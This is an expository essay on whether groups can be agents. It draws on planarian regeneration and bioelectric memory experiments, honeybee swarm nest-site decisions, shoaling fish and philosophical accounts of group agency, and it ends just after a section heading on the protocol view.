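Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. Barium chloride blocks their potassium channels, which cells need to control the voltage across their membranes. Worms in a barium solution lose their heads, then grow new ones that tolerate barium. Fields and Levin argue that trial and error among cells cannot explain this. Bacteria can adapt when a rare mutant survives and multiplies, but planarian cells do not turn over fast enough for that.

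An earlier study of these worms pooled many animals before measuring their gene expression, which would hide any differences between individuals. It also had no control for the effects of regrowth itself. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026) addressed both problems. The experimenters kept each worm alone, 50 in barium chloride and 35 in water. Some of the worms in barium died, but most lost their heads and regrew them. After 23 days the experimenters measured gene expression in 12 worms with barium-tolerant heads, six intact worms, and six worms that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water.

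The barium worms differed from the intact ones in the activity of 132 of about 39,700 genes, whereas the worms regrown from tails differed in 1,853. Only 42 genes were on both lists, so most of the changes in the barium worms were not general effects of regrowth. Several genes for ion channels and pumps had become more active. The worms regrown from tails are an imperfect control because a tail piece has to rebuild most of a body, while the barium worms rebuilt only a head. Kapsetaki and colleagues also note that the usual regrowth genes may have switched on at a time they didn't sample.

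Fields and Levin themselves raise the rival explanation, that the cells may be using an existing stress response. Many disturbances *depolarise* cells, which means they reduce the voltage across the membrane. If planarian cells respond to the loss of voltage, whatever its cause, then barium creates a problem they have met before, even though barium itself is new to them.

Some of the new results favour this explanation. Ten of the 12 worms fell into one cluster, whereas one might expect a variety of solutions if each worm had searched separately through the possible patterns of gene expression. Kapsetaki and colleagues say the other two worms are too few to establish a second cluster. Many of the genes that were more active in the ten worms than in the other two are involved in responses to heavy metals such as copper and cadmium. In a separate comparison, only two gene transcripts differed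 consistently between worms kept alone and worms kept in groups of 30, so the worms evidently did not depend on one another to adapt.

Convergence does not settle the question, because the worms were clones and a shared search procedure could lead them all to the same result. Researchers could test this better by exposing worms to other causes of depolarisation. If the same genes changed each time, the worms would probably be using an existing response. Researchers could also disable the genes that barium-tolerant worms normally use. If the worms then survived by changing a different set, that would be much stronger evidence that they can reach the same goal by different means.

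### Flatworms with two heads

Neighbouring cells exchange ions and other small molecules through channels called *gap junctions*, so the voltage of one cell affects the voltages of others. Octanol, an alcohol, blocks these channels. Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009), in *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*, found that disrupting gap junctions could make a planarian fragment grow a head at both ends. The worms kept this new body axis through later rounds of regrowth without further treatment. Blocking three gap-junction genes had the same effect as octanol, so a side effect of the drug is a less likely explanation.

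Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, studied what happens to such worms when they are cut again. They removed the heads and tails of genetically identical *Dugesia japonica* worms, kept the trunks in octanol for three days, and examined them after 21 days. Of 593 trunks, 25% had grown two heads, 72% looked normal, and about 3% had irregular bodies without eyes.

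Octanol washes out of the tissue within about a day. When the experimenters cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms and left the trunks in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. The worms kept growing two heads through months of repeated cutting, and also when they reproduced by splitting in two on their own.

The drug had also altered the worms that looked normal, although Durant and colleagues at first thought it had not worked on them. When they cut 155 of these worms in plain water, as late as eight weeks after the original amputation, 23% grew two heads, which untreated trunks of this size never do. The worms that grew back with one head were still altered, since later cuts produced two heads in about the same proportion. A second dose of octanol made little difference, with 24.5% of 439 worms growing two heads.

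Durant and colleagues call these normal-looking worms *cryptic*. If one in four one-headed worms becomes two-headed at each cut, about 75 of 100 cryptic worms would still have one head after the first cut, 56 after the second and 42 after the third, because two-headed worms do not change back on their own.

Durant and colleagues next looked for what distinguishes a cryptic worm from an ordinary one. They examined nerve and head tissue, a gene active early in head formation, a gene active in tails, and the distribution of dividing stem cells. The cryptic worms looked ordinary in all of these. The researchers then applied a dye that glows more brightly where cells are depolarised. An ordinary worm is more depolarised at the head end than at the tail, but cryptic worms had a second depolarised region at the tail end.

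The dye shows nothing about tissue deeper than about 50 micrometres. The comparison also concentrated on cryptic worms that later grew two heads, so it does not establish whether the voltage pattern could have predicted which worms would do so.

Changing the voltage gives stronger evidence that it matters. The drug SCH-28080 blocks an ion pump and *hyperpolarises* planarian cells, increasing the voltage across their membranes. Of 102 two-headed worms that received it after a cut, 34% grew back with one head, and these worms still grew one head after at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 controls remained two-headed. In cryptic worms, the drug reduced two-headed regrowth to 1 worm in 100.

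The first round of regrowth proves little by itself, because this drug suppresses heads in general. The review *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that it can produce worms with no head at all. The more important result is that the worms kept growing one head in later rounds. The same review describes another drug, ivermectin, which opens chloride channels and produces two heads when the surrounding solution contains enough chloride to depolarise the cells. Two drugs with different chemical targets therefore produce the same body plan, as expected if voltage is part of the cause.

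### Why a rewritable target is stronger evidence than an end state

A room that always settles at 20 degrees may have a thermostat, or it may have thick walls and a mild climate. But if someone turns a dial to 23 and leaves, and the room then returns to 23 whenever a window has been open, the temperature is hard to explain without a stored setting. The two-headed worms resemble the room with the dial, because they restore the new form after injury even though the treatment was brief and the drug is gone. The experimenters also changed the outcome without instructing individual cells, which is the kind of intervention Levin's framework requires.

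Persistence alone, however, does not show that a system has a separate setting for the state it returns to. If one hard push moves a marble into the second of two hollows in a tray, the marble will stay there and return after small pushes, even though the tray has no setting apart from the marble's position. A two-headed worm might work in the same way. Its trunk might grow two heads because it comes from a body that already has two.

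The cryptic worms are harder to explain this way. They look normal, but the form they will regrow after the next cut is uncertain, much as a room can still be at 20 degrees just after someone has turned the thermostat to 23. Something other than visible anatomy must affect what grows.

It is less clear that this is a new target. A dial set to 23 reliably produces 23, whereas a cryptic worm grows one head three times out of four. In Durant and colleagues' own model, the cryptic state results from the breakdown of a memory that normally keeps the outcome at one head. If so, octanol removed a reliable target in the cryptic worms without replacing it. Only the two-headed worms reliably restore a new form.

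The stored information may also be very simple. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* describes frogs that regrew legs, complete with toes, after a change in membrane voltage at the wound. The change triggered the cells to build something they could already build, and contained no information about toes. A depolarised tail end may likewise only trigger the growth of a head, in which case the worm stores where heads go but not what they look like.

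Deer antlers may involve a more detailed memory, one that specifies a position within a branched structure rather than a choice between head and tail. Levin cites deer farmers' observation that a wound on an antler leads to an extra branch at the same place in later years, even though the original antlers have fallen off. The record must therefore be somewhere else, and he locates it in the growth plate on the scalp. But lasting damage to the growth plate could have the same effect, so one would have to rule that out before calling the extra branch a target.

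### Nerves and chemical gradients as rival explanations

Self-organising processes can also account for much of what the two-headed worms do. In *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (2019), Pietak, Bischof and colleagues model regrowth with *morphogens*, substances whose concentration affects which body part the cells build. In their model, nerve fibres carry some of these substances toward the head and others toward the tail. After a cut, the remaining fibres rebuild the concentration gradients, and the gradients determine which end becomes the head. This works in fragments of very different sizes.

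In this model, a two-headed worm has nerve fibres arranged in mirror image, so its trunk rebuilds a gradient that produces a head at each end. Levin's laboratory has also tracked the fluid flow driven by hair-like cilia on the skin of two-headed worms, and found that the tissue reorients to match the new body axis. The lasting change could then be in the tissue's physical arrangement, without a separate voltage memory.

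Cryptic worms are a problem for this explanation, because they have one head and apparently normal nerves. But the marker Durant and colleagues used shows where the nerves are, not in which direction they carry substances. Measuring the direction of transport in cryptic worms would help decide between the two accounts.

The other rival explanation goes back to the biologist T. H. Morgan, who reported in 1898 that very short pieces of planarian often grow two heads. He later proposed that the amount of some material changes gradually along the body, so the two ends of a short piece differ too little to become different parts. Cleland, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea without octanol in *A comparative analysis of planarian regeneration specificity reveals tissue polarity contributions*. In *Girardia sinensis*, 36% of 1 mm pieces from worms 18 mm long grew two heads, while most 2 mm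 pieces grew back normally. None of the 394 pieces from another species, *Schmidtea mediterranea*, grew two heads.

The size of the original worm also mattered. In a further comparison, 1 mm pieces grew two heads in 40% of cases when they came from worms 18 mm long, in 25% when the worms were 12 mm long, and never when they were 6 mm long. A gradient explains why, because if a signal falls evenly from 100 at the tail to 0 at the head, the ends of a 1 mm piece differ by about 17 units in a 6 mm worm but by less than 6 in an 18 mm worm.

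Planarians have such a gradient in Wnt signalling, a chemical pathway that promotes tails where it is strong and allows heads where it is weak. When Cleland and colleagues used a drug to flatten the gradient before cutting, more pieces grew two heads. The journal's editors found the evidence for differences between species convincing but thought some of the results were over-interpreted.

This work suggests another explanation for the cryptic worms. If octanol made their Wnt gradient permanently flatter, they could look normal and still sometimes regrow two heads. They would have a lasting change in one quantity, without a target of two heads. Durant and colleagues found no significant difference in the activity of a Wnt receptor gene between the tails of cryptic and ordinary worms, but this does not measure the slope of the signal along the body. A direct test would measure that slope in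 cryptic worms, then steepen it without changing the voltage pattern. If the worms returned to reliably regrowing one head, the case for voltage as the store would be much weaker.

Voltage and Wnt signalling may also be parts of a single process. Durant and colleagues think that voltage acts first and that the genes for building heads and tails respond to it. In that case both measurements could be correct, and the question would be whether voltage sustains Wnt signalling between injuries or Wnt signalling sustains voltage.

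Some of these results have more independent support than others. Cleland and colleagues, who work in a different laboratory, confirmed Morgan's two-headed worms in the genus he probably used. Marsh and Beams controlled the body axis electrically in the 1940s and 1950s, before Levin's work, according to *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism*. But the studies by Oviedo and colleagues and by Durant and colleagues, and the barium study by Kapsetaki and colleagues, all come from Levin's laboratory, and Fields is an author of the Durant study. The hidden change in cryptic worms most needs repeating in other laboratories, because the argument for a stored target relies on it more than on any other result.

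### Heads shaped like those of other species

Octanol can also change the shape of a head. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015) used *Girardia dorotocephala*, which has a pointed head with two long flaps. They kept fragments in octanol for three days and then in water for seven. Across more than 243 worms, some heads had the usual shape, and others were triangular like those of *D. japonica*, rounded like those of *S. mediterranea*, or thick-necked with cat-like flaps like those of *Polycelis felina*. Hexanol, a similar alcohol that does not block gap junctions effectively, did not change head shape.

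The resemblance was much closer for one species than for the other two. Emmons-Bell and colleagues calculated distances between average head shapes, with smaller numbers for more similar shapes:

| Octanol-treated heads that looked like | Distance from that species | Distance from untreated *G. dorotocephala* heads after ten days of regrowth |
|---|---|---|
| *P. felina* | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| *D. japonica* | 0.14 | 0.14 |
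| *S. mediterranea* | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The heads resembling those of *P. felina* are a clear match. The other two kinds were no closer to the heads of the foreign species than to newly regrown heads of their own species. They looked more foreign when compared with fully grown adults, so incomplete growth may explain part of the effect. It is less likely to explain why the brain proportions and the distribution of stem cells inside the heads also resembled those of the other species.

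These changes did not last. By day 30, without further cutting, the triangular heads had regained the species' normal shape, and the rounded heads had become more triangular. The voltage pattern, which octanol had split into more regions, also returned to normal in worms that had finished remodelling.

Here the worm corrected an abnormal form, whereas the cryptic worms had a normal form but could grow back a different one. A body with a stored target could show both effects, depending on whether a treatment had disturbed the target or only the current state. The comparison would be stronger if a single species showed both.

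Emmons-Bell and colleagues also offer a rival explanation, a computer simulation with no stored head shape. Fixed cells give off a substance that repels mobile cells, and the mobile cells push against an elastic boundary. Switching off different fixed cells produced all four kinds of head, with roughly the right proportions. The ratio of two measured lengths was 1.79 in the simulated rounded head and 1.92 in the real one, though for *P. felina* it was 5.0 in the simulation and 7.4 in the real head. Because the modellers chose which cells to switch off and how stiff to make the boundary, the simulation shows only that local rules could produce these shapes, not that worms use them.

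Local rules could also explain the return to normal. Once the gap junctions work again and new cells replace the old ones, the usual interactions between cells would produce a normal head. Evidence for a stored head shape would require a worm that keeps a foreign head and regrows it after amputation in plain water, but the worms in this experiment returned to the normal head shape.

### The level at which the goal exists

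The number of heads is a property of the worm's whole body, while a single cell has properties such as a voltage, a pattern of active genes and a set of neighbours. If the two-headed worms have a goal in the minimal sense, it is therefore a goal of the tissue. Each cell may still follow a rule about its own surroundings, such as helping to form a head when nearby cells are depolarised, just as a foraging ant responds to the food in her own crop and not to the colony's total food supply.

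The early activity of the cells does not fix the outcome either. Durant and colleagues let trunks regrow in water for two days, until cells at the rear wound had begun to form a tail and a tail gene had become active there. They then added octanol, which changes communication across the tissue, for three days. The tail gene's activity disappeared in three of ten worms and weakened in three more.

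The goal also does not depend on particular cells. According to Emmons-Bell and colleagues, a planarian replaces all its cells in 30 days, yet the two-headed form lasts for months. If a group is strictly defined as a particular set of members, the group has changed completely while the goal has stayed the same. A defender of the group view can reply that a tissue, like a colony, remains the same group as its members are gradually replaced.

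Abstract signalling rules cannot determine by themselves whether a worm grows one head or two, although they outlast the cells that follow them and so might seem to be the agent behind a goal that persists. A two-headed worm and its one-headed clone have the same genes and, as far as anyone knows, the same abstract rules for how cells respond to one another. They differ in a physical state, which may be a voltage pattern, an arrangement of nerves or a chemical gradient. A running protocol can determine the number of heads because it includes the current state of the cells that carry it out. The tissue includes that state too, so these experiments give no reason to call one of them the agent and not the other.

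## The view that the group is the agent

A flatworm's tissue can restore the worm's number of heads, which is not a property of any single cell. Defenders of the group view argue that the goal in such cases belongs to the interacting members together, and that the agency therefore does too. To support this, they need a general test for agency that does not assume every agent is a single organism. Philosophers have developed such a test for human organisations, and it can be applied with some care to groups of bees and fish.

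### List and Pettit's conditions

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit first define an agent in general, then ask which groups fit the definition. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, restates the definition as three conditions. An agent has: *representational states*, which depict how things are; *motivational states*, which depict how the agent would like them to be; and the capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit regard these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

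The conditions concern only what a state does, so a company's sales forecast can depict the market and its budget can depict what it is trying to achieve, provided that both guide what the company does. The shoppers in a supermarket have no such shared states, so they are not a group agent. Two people who carry a piano downstairs together are not a group agent either, because their own intentions are enough to explain what they do. List calls the piano case *joint agency* to distinguish it from group agency.

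List's conditions for agency don't include consciousness. He argues, on the basis of a disputed theory of consciousness, that group agents probably have no experiences, but he doesn't think this makes them any less agents. He also admits that the conditions are easy to meet. Even a thermostat might meet them, though he sees little gain in calling it an agent when a simpler mechanical explanation is available.

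List thinks there is a gain in treating a firm as an agent. The best economic theories of how firms behave in markets treat the firm itself as having beliefs and preferences, and he argues that people should accept that the things their best theories refer to exist, unless they find a reason not to. A parallel argument for bees would need a successful theory that treats the swarm, and not only the individual bee, as the decision-maker.

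### Three judges and one court

List and Pettit use an example from legal theory to show that a group's beliefs are more than a summary of its members' beliefs. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is legally liable if and only if he did a certain thing and his contract obliged him not to do it. All three judges accept this rule but disagree about the facts.

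| | Did he do it? | Did the contract forbid it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions are not. If the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he is not. If it votes on liability alone, it clears him, and must then reject one of the premises to stay consistent, although a majority accepts each of them. Either way, a court that follows the law consistently has to hold at least one view that most of its members reject.

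The court's judgement still depends on the judges, who cast all the votes, but the example shows that one cannot infer the court's view on a question directly from its members' views on that question. The judgement also depends on the voting rule, because the same three judges produce opposite verdicts under different rules. Defenders of the protocol view can cite that fact too.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

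In late spring or early summer, a large honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about two-thirds of the workers, and they cluster near the old hive for a few days while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, search for a new cavity. A scout that finds a good one returns to the cluster and performs a *waggle dance*. She runs forward while shaking her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site. Other scouts follow her dance, inspect the site and may dance for it themselves.

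Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well this process works on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has few trees and so few natural nest sites. They offered each of five swarms five nest boxes. One box held 40 litres and the other four held 15 litres, a size bees accept when they find nothing better. All five had small entrances of the same size. The person who counted scouts at the boxes did not know which box was the large one.

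Four of the five swarms chose the large box. If each swarm had picked at random, the probability of exactly four correct choices would have been 0.0064. In the first trial, the scouts found all four small boxes before the large one, one of them nearly four hours earlier. In the trial that failed, scouts visited the large box but hardly danced for it, for reasons Seeley and Buhrman could not identify.

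The scouts' dances explain much of this success. In the two swarms that Seeley and Buhrman filmed, dances for a 40-litre box contained an average of 37.5 and 34.8 waggle runs, compared with 14.2 and 13.3 for a 15-litre box. Scouts from the better box danced for about twice as long and returned faster to the start of each run. Their recruits also danced strongly, so the better box's advantage grew. American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* describes similar work with swarms of about 4,000 bees, in which researchers labelled every bee so they could trace each dance to a particular scout.

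Scouts gradually lose interest in any site, even a good one, and stop visiting it. A site therefore needs a steady supply of recruits to remain under consideration. Seeley and Buhrman point out that weak dancing for a mediocre site brings in just enough recruits to keep it available while other scouts continue to search.

In preliminary trials with two boxes, three swarms switched to the other box when their favourite deteriorated. One of them had strongly preferred a 40-litre box to a 15-litre one. At 12:30 the experimenters made the preferred box unattractive by enlarging its entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres. The number of scouts there fell at once, the number at the other box rose, and at 13:28 the swarm took off toward the other box. Unlike Smith's wasp, which built a second funnel over a hole, these swarms responded to the change in a way that still led to an acceptable home.

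### Stop signals and the quorum

Scouts also interfere with one another's dances. A scout may butt her head against a dancer while producing a brief vibration, the *stop signal*. A single signal usually has no immediate effect, but several make the dancer more likely to stop. Seeley et al. (2011) gave two swarms a choice between identical boxes and marked the scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and 24 from scouts that had visited the same box as the dancer.

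Two other swarms had only one box. During the decision, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. So most of the signalling before a choice depends on there being a rival site.

Seeley et al. used a mathematical model to work out why it matters which dancers receive stop signals when two sites are equally good. Suppose 60 scouts favour site A and 40 favour site B. If scouts simply persuade one another to switch sites, the model predicts that the swarm drifts back to an even split and stays there. Sending stop signals indiscriminately does not prevent this. But if scouts mainly stop dancers for the other site, 60 scouts can send signals to B's dancers, while only 40 can send them to A's. Above a critical rate of signalling, A's lead grows until the swarm settles on A. The model also predicts that when one site is sufficiently better, the swarm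 will converge on it.

The swarm does not have to wait for every scout to agree. Scouts appear to respond to a *quorum*, a sufficient number of other scouts at one site, which Seeley and Visscher investigated in *Quorum sensing during nest-site selection by honeybee swarms* (2004). Shortly before a swarm leaves, there are usually at least ten scouts outside the chosen cavity and probably more inside. Scouts then return to the cluster and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. After piping began in the marked swarms, dancers received 185 stop signals from scouts of the other site and 210 from scouts of their own, in line with the number of scouts from each site. By then the signals were stopping dances in general, which helps bring all the scouts back to the cluster before it flies.

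### Whether the swarm meets the conditions

The number of scouts committed to each site is a good candidate for the swarm's representational state. It varies with the site's quality, changes when an experimenter changes the site, and determines where the swarm goes. It can also be wrong, as it was in the trial where few scouts danced for the best box, and this counts in its favour because a representational state should be able to misrepresent the world.

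The individual scouts need not hold this ranking. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, built a model in which no scout compares one site with another. A scout that is not dancing takes up a given site with probability

*p* = (1 − λ)π + λ*f*.

Here π is her chance of finding the site without help, *f* is the proportion of scouts dancing for it, and λ, from 0 to 1, is the weight that dances have in her search. If π is 0.05 and λ is 0.8, a site with no dancers attracts her with probability 0.01. If 30% of the scouts are dancing for it, the probability rises to 0.25. Once she has inspected the site, she dances for a time that depends on her own imperfect estimate of its quality.

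List and colleagues simulated 200 scouts choosing among five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10, so the best two were hard to tell apart. The simulated swarms were reliable over a wide range of settings, but became unreliable if scouts ignored the dances or copied them without judging the site themselves. The swarm does well because its scouts rely on one another to decide where to look but judge the quality of each site independently.

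This resembles a well-known result about juries. If three jurors each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. This probability approaches 100% as more such jurors are added. If two of the three jurors copy the third, it stays at 60%.

The motivational condition is harder to assess. Every scout has much the same preference for a roomy cavity with a small entrance, so the swarm's preference seems to be just the one its scouts share. The court can hold a view that most judges reject, but the swarm shows no such difference from its members. List and Pettit's definition does not require this difference, but without it, attributing a "desire" to the swarm adds little to a description of what the scouts prefer.

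The swarm meets the third condition more clearly. Thousands of bees fly to one place together, and most of them have never inspected any of the sites.

Seeley et al. offer another reason to take the swarm seriously as a decision-maker, its similarity to a brain. In several models of how primates make decisions, populations of neurons accumulate noisy evidence for different options, each population inhibits the others, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. The swarm has the same arrangement, with scouts in place of neurons. People ordinarily say that the monkey chooses, not its neurons, so saying that only the bees choose would require some further difference between the two cases.

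A monkey's brain controls a body with many goals over a lifetime, whereas a swarm makes this choice once and then settles as a colony. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a group can make a decision than that a group is an agent in every respect that a monkey is.

### Shoals that find the dark

Golden shiners, small freshwater fish, prefer shade. Andrew Berdahl and colleagues reported in 2013 that shoals follow shade much better than single fish do. They found that a fish swims faster where it is brighter and slower where it is darker, and that it tends to stay near other fish. These two habits are enough to turn the whole shoal, so their explanation does not involve each fish making a rough guess about the right direction and the shoal averaging the guesses.

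A row of fish swimming side by side can turn toward the dark even if each fish responds only to its neighbours and the light where it is. Suppose the row is 20 centimetres wide, with its left end in brighter water. The fish on the left swim at 6 centimetres per second and those on the right at 4. If the row stays together, it turns right, toward the dark, at (6 − 4)/20 = 0.1 radians per second, or about 6 degrees per second. In simulations, fish can find the shade together even when none of them has information about the direction in which the light changes.

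Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, analyse this case with a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The shoal's problem is to reach darker water, which requires information about how the light changes from place to place. A single fish may sample only one point at a time, but a shoal samples many. Pilgrim and colleagues hold that these samples together represent the light gradient, that the shoal responds to it through the differences in the fish's speed, and that attraction between the fish holds the shoal together while it turns.

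On this analysis, the shoal does something different in kind from what a single fish does. By contrast, a flock of pigeons that averages its members' preferred directions does what a single bird does, but more accurately. If *n* birds make independent errors, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/*n*. The flock combines estimates that its birds already have, but the individual shiners need not have any estimate of the right direction.

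Calling the spread of light levels a representation is more debatable. A cart turns toward mud when one of its wheels enters the mud and slows down, and we can explain this without saying that the axle represents the softness of the ground. The case for representation is stronger for the shoal, because the fish supply their own energy, keep correcting the distances between them, and follow the shade when it moves. This behavior makes shade a goal of the shoal in the minimal sense. It is weaker evidence that the shoal itself has a motivational state, since each fish slows down in the dark even when it is alone.

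### How a whole can solve problems its parts cannot

Watson offers a way to measure how much agency a whole has beyond that of its parts. The parts often have incompatible tendencies, which he calls *frustration*. The whole is competent to the extent that it resolves these frustrations, which can require *delayed gratification*, like climbing a ridge to reach a lower point beyond it.

For example, suppose a group has four members, each of which can be in state A or state B. Members 1 and 2 form a close pair, as do members 3 and 4. When two members match, the tie between them scores 3 points if they are in the same pair and 1 point if they are not. If members 1 and 2 are in state A and members 3 and 4 are in state B, the total is 6, although it would be 10 if all four matched. If member 1 alone switches to B, the group loses 3 points from its tie with member 2 and gains 2 from its ties with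 members 3 and 4, so the total falls to 5. If member 2 then switches as well, the total rises to 10. Members that accept only immediate improvements will never make the first switch.

But the ties can change with experience. Suppose members 1 and 3 have often ended up in the same state before, and each time this strengthened the tie between them, until it had a weight of 3 in their behaviour. Member 1 now has ties with a total weight of 4 pulling it toward B and 3 holding it in A, so it switches, and member 2 follows. Measured by the original scores, the group has gone from 6 to 5 to 10. The knowledge that gets the group past the obstacle is in the ties between its members, since no member has become cleverer or learned the group's total score.

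Watson requires this competency to belong to the whole, and not just to the way it was built. A honeybee swarm passes up acceptable boxes for hours and often ends with a better one, which looks like delayed gratification. The swarm learns about particular sites during its search, but its patience comes from rules its members inherited, because natural selection gave scouts the habit of dancing weakly for mediocre sites. On Watson's account, a group that learned to be patient by changing its members' relationships would have a stronger claim to agency of its own.

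Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, apply similar reasoning to tissues. They attribute intelligence to a collective only if it comes from the functional relationships between the members, not from how clever the members are. An individual cell cannot determine whether a hand has the right number of fingers, but a tissue can. In frog embryos with an eye in the tail, the eye's cells can connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain, and the resulting animals can see.

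Watson and Levin also reject the usual contrast between an individual and a collective. An animal is a collective of cells, its cells contain the descendants of bacteria, and its brain is a collective of neurons that are not individually intelligent. Someone who denies agency to every collective would therefore have to deny it to animals. This is a good reply to the claim that having members prevents a group from being an agent. It does not show that a particular colony is an agent because, as Watson and Levin say, the connections between members have to be of the right kind.

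A further difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which parts' actions led to a shared success. When a swarm moves into a good cavity, thousands of bees benefit, though only a few scouts found it. For a group to learn better relationships among its members, success has to strengthen the relationships that contributed to it. Watson and Levin argue that brains and evolving organisms face the same difficulty, and that networks can sometimes learn through local changes alone, without any signal about how well the whole has done. They conjecture that the same relationships let a group evolve as a unit and think as one.

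### A model of ants that predict

Daniel Friedman and colleagues used active inference to simulate an ant colony foraging in a T-shaped maze in *Active Inferants* (2021). Each ant acts on predictions about what it will sense and prefers to sense pheromone. The pheromone it deposits changes what other ants sense later, and trails to the food emerge from these interactions.

The model connects Fields and Levin's framework to colony foraging in a simulation that researchers can run and alter. It gives less support to the claim that the colony itself makes predictions, because in the simulation the ants make the predictions and the colony's trail is the result. Friedman and colleagues regard the model as a step toward models with several nested levels. A stronger colony-level model would assign expectations to the colony as a whole and predict its response to a new disturbance more accurately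 than the model of separate ants does.

### Unity of purpose and selection between colonies

The philosopher Samir Okasha sets a stricter standard in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He argues that treating an evolved organism as an agent makes sense only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits work together toward a single overall goal. An animal's eyes, legs and stomach all contribute to its survival and reproduction. If its parts had evolved to serve competing ends, there would be no single goal to attribute to the whole.

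A colony has this unity only if its members' traits contribute to the colony's success. Seeley and Buhrman call the honeybee swarm a "supraorganismal entity" for this reason. They draw on *multilevel selection theory*, which holds that groups can evolve to be highly organised when selection between groups outweighs selection within them. The theory gives Wheeler's idea of the colony as an organism, or *superorganism*, an evolutionary basis it lacked in 1911.

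Suppose that in half of all colonies, scouts dance in proportion to the quality of a site, and 60% of these colonies survive the winter. In the other half, scouts dance equally for every site, and 40% survive. After one winter, colonies with discriminating scouts make up 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20), or 60%, of the survivors. The habit has spread entirely through differences in survival between colonies, since no scout gained an advantage over her nestmates by having it.

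Many biologists describe the same process in terms of *inclusive fitness*, which counts the effect of a worker's behaviour on relatives that share her genes. Pilgrim and colleagues use this description to explain why ants cooperate when choosing a nest. A worker that rarely reproduces can still pass on her genes by helping the queen reproduce. Both descriptions imply that workers' interests largely coincide with the colony's success, so Okasha's requirement does not depend on choosing between them.

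A comparison between bee species also suggests that selection has fitted the process to the colony's needs. The western honeybee nests in cavities, which are scarce and vary in quality. The dwarf honeybee *Apis florea* hangs a single comb from a twig in the open, and suitable twigs are plentiful. Biologists have argued that its swarms therefore need to agree on where to fly more than they need to find the best site. Seeley and Buhrman acknowledge one gap in the evidence that western honeybees choose well. They ranked the boxes by what bees prefer and assumed, without measuring it in this study, that colonies do better in the boxes they prefer.

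### Is the group's behaviour only a by-product?

Critics of the group view can reply that a useful group-level result need not be something the group does. In 1966 the biologist George Williams distinguished a herd of fast deer from a fast herd of deer. If each deer evolved to run fast for its own safety, the herd is fast without any adaptation of its own. Pilgrim and colleagues give similar cases. Animals that each try to hide behind others form a dense herd, and sentinels that keep watch for their own sake also protect their neighbours.

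The shiners may well belong here. Each fish benefits from slowing down in the dark and from staying near others, and these habits could lead the shoal to shade without any selection for shoals that find it. This is a good reason to deny that the shoal is an agent by Okasha's standard, but not by the minimal standard, which concerns whether the shoal now corrects for disturbances, not why its members evolved to behave as they do.

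The objection is weaker for honeybees. A stop signal only changes another bee's behaviour, and scouts aim it mainly at bees dancing for the other site until the choice is made. This pattern would be hard to explain by any benefit to the signaller apart from its effect on the swarm. A scout cannot found a colony by herself, so she gains from a good site only if the rest of the swarm goes there with the queen.

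A group can also perform differently from its members on the same task, which suggests that its behaviour is not just theirs on a larger scale. Pilgrim and colleagues report that when individual ants choose a nest, a *decoy* (an inferior extra option) can change how they rank the others, while whole colonies resist this effect. Colonies also choose better than single ants when two nests are hard to tell apart, but worse when the difference is obvious, because a colony can amplify a few early mistakes. These results show that interaction can improve or worsen a decision. They don't establish whether that change should be attributed to the colony or to the rules of interaction.

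### Conflict within the group

The other main objection is that members of a group have interests of their own. A member can save effort and still benefit from what the others provide. Pilgrim and colleagues cite evidence that groups of selfish members detect predators less often than cooperative groups. If members work against one another, the group seems to lack the unity of purpose that Okasha requires.

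Some apparent conflict is harmless. Scouts that butt rival dancers disagree about where to go, but all of them benefit if the swarm finds a good home and stays together. Their interference helps the swarm decide, much as inhibition between neurons helps a brain decide. The shoal avoids most free-riding because a fish that follows the others also affects where they go, so it cannot easily benefit without contributing. Pilgrim and colleagues call this *participatory computation*.

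Other conflicts are real, such as the one over egg-laying in honeybees. Workers do not mate, but some lay unfertilised eggs, which can develop into males. A worker that does this favours her own sons over the queen's. Other workers eat most of these eggs, which limits the conflict without removing its cause. Defenders of the group view can answer that animals also contain conflict. A cancer is a lineage of cells that multiplies at the body's expense, and the immune system destroys some of these cells. If occasional cancer does not stop an animal from being an agent, occasional egg-laying by workers should not by itself disqualify a colony.

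According to this reply, unity is a matter of degree, and the degree can differ from one activity to another. Most cells in an animal's body descend from one fertilised egg and leave no descendants outside that body, so there is little conflict among the cells of a tissue regrowing a head. Honeybee workers have nearly identical interests when they choose a nest but not when they raise males, so a colony may count as a single agent in the first activity and as a set of partly competing agents in the second.

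## The view that the protocol is the agent and the members its substrate

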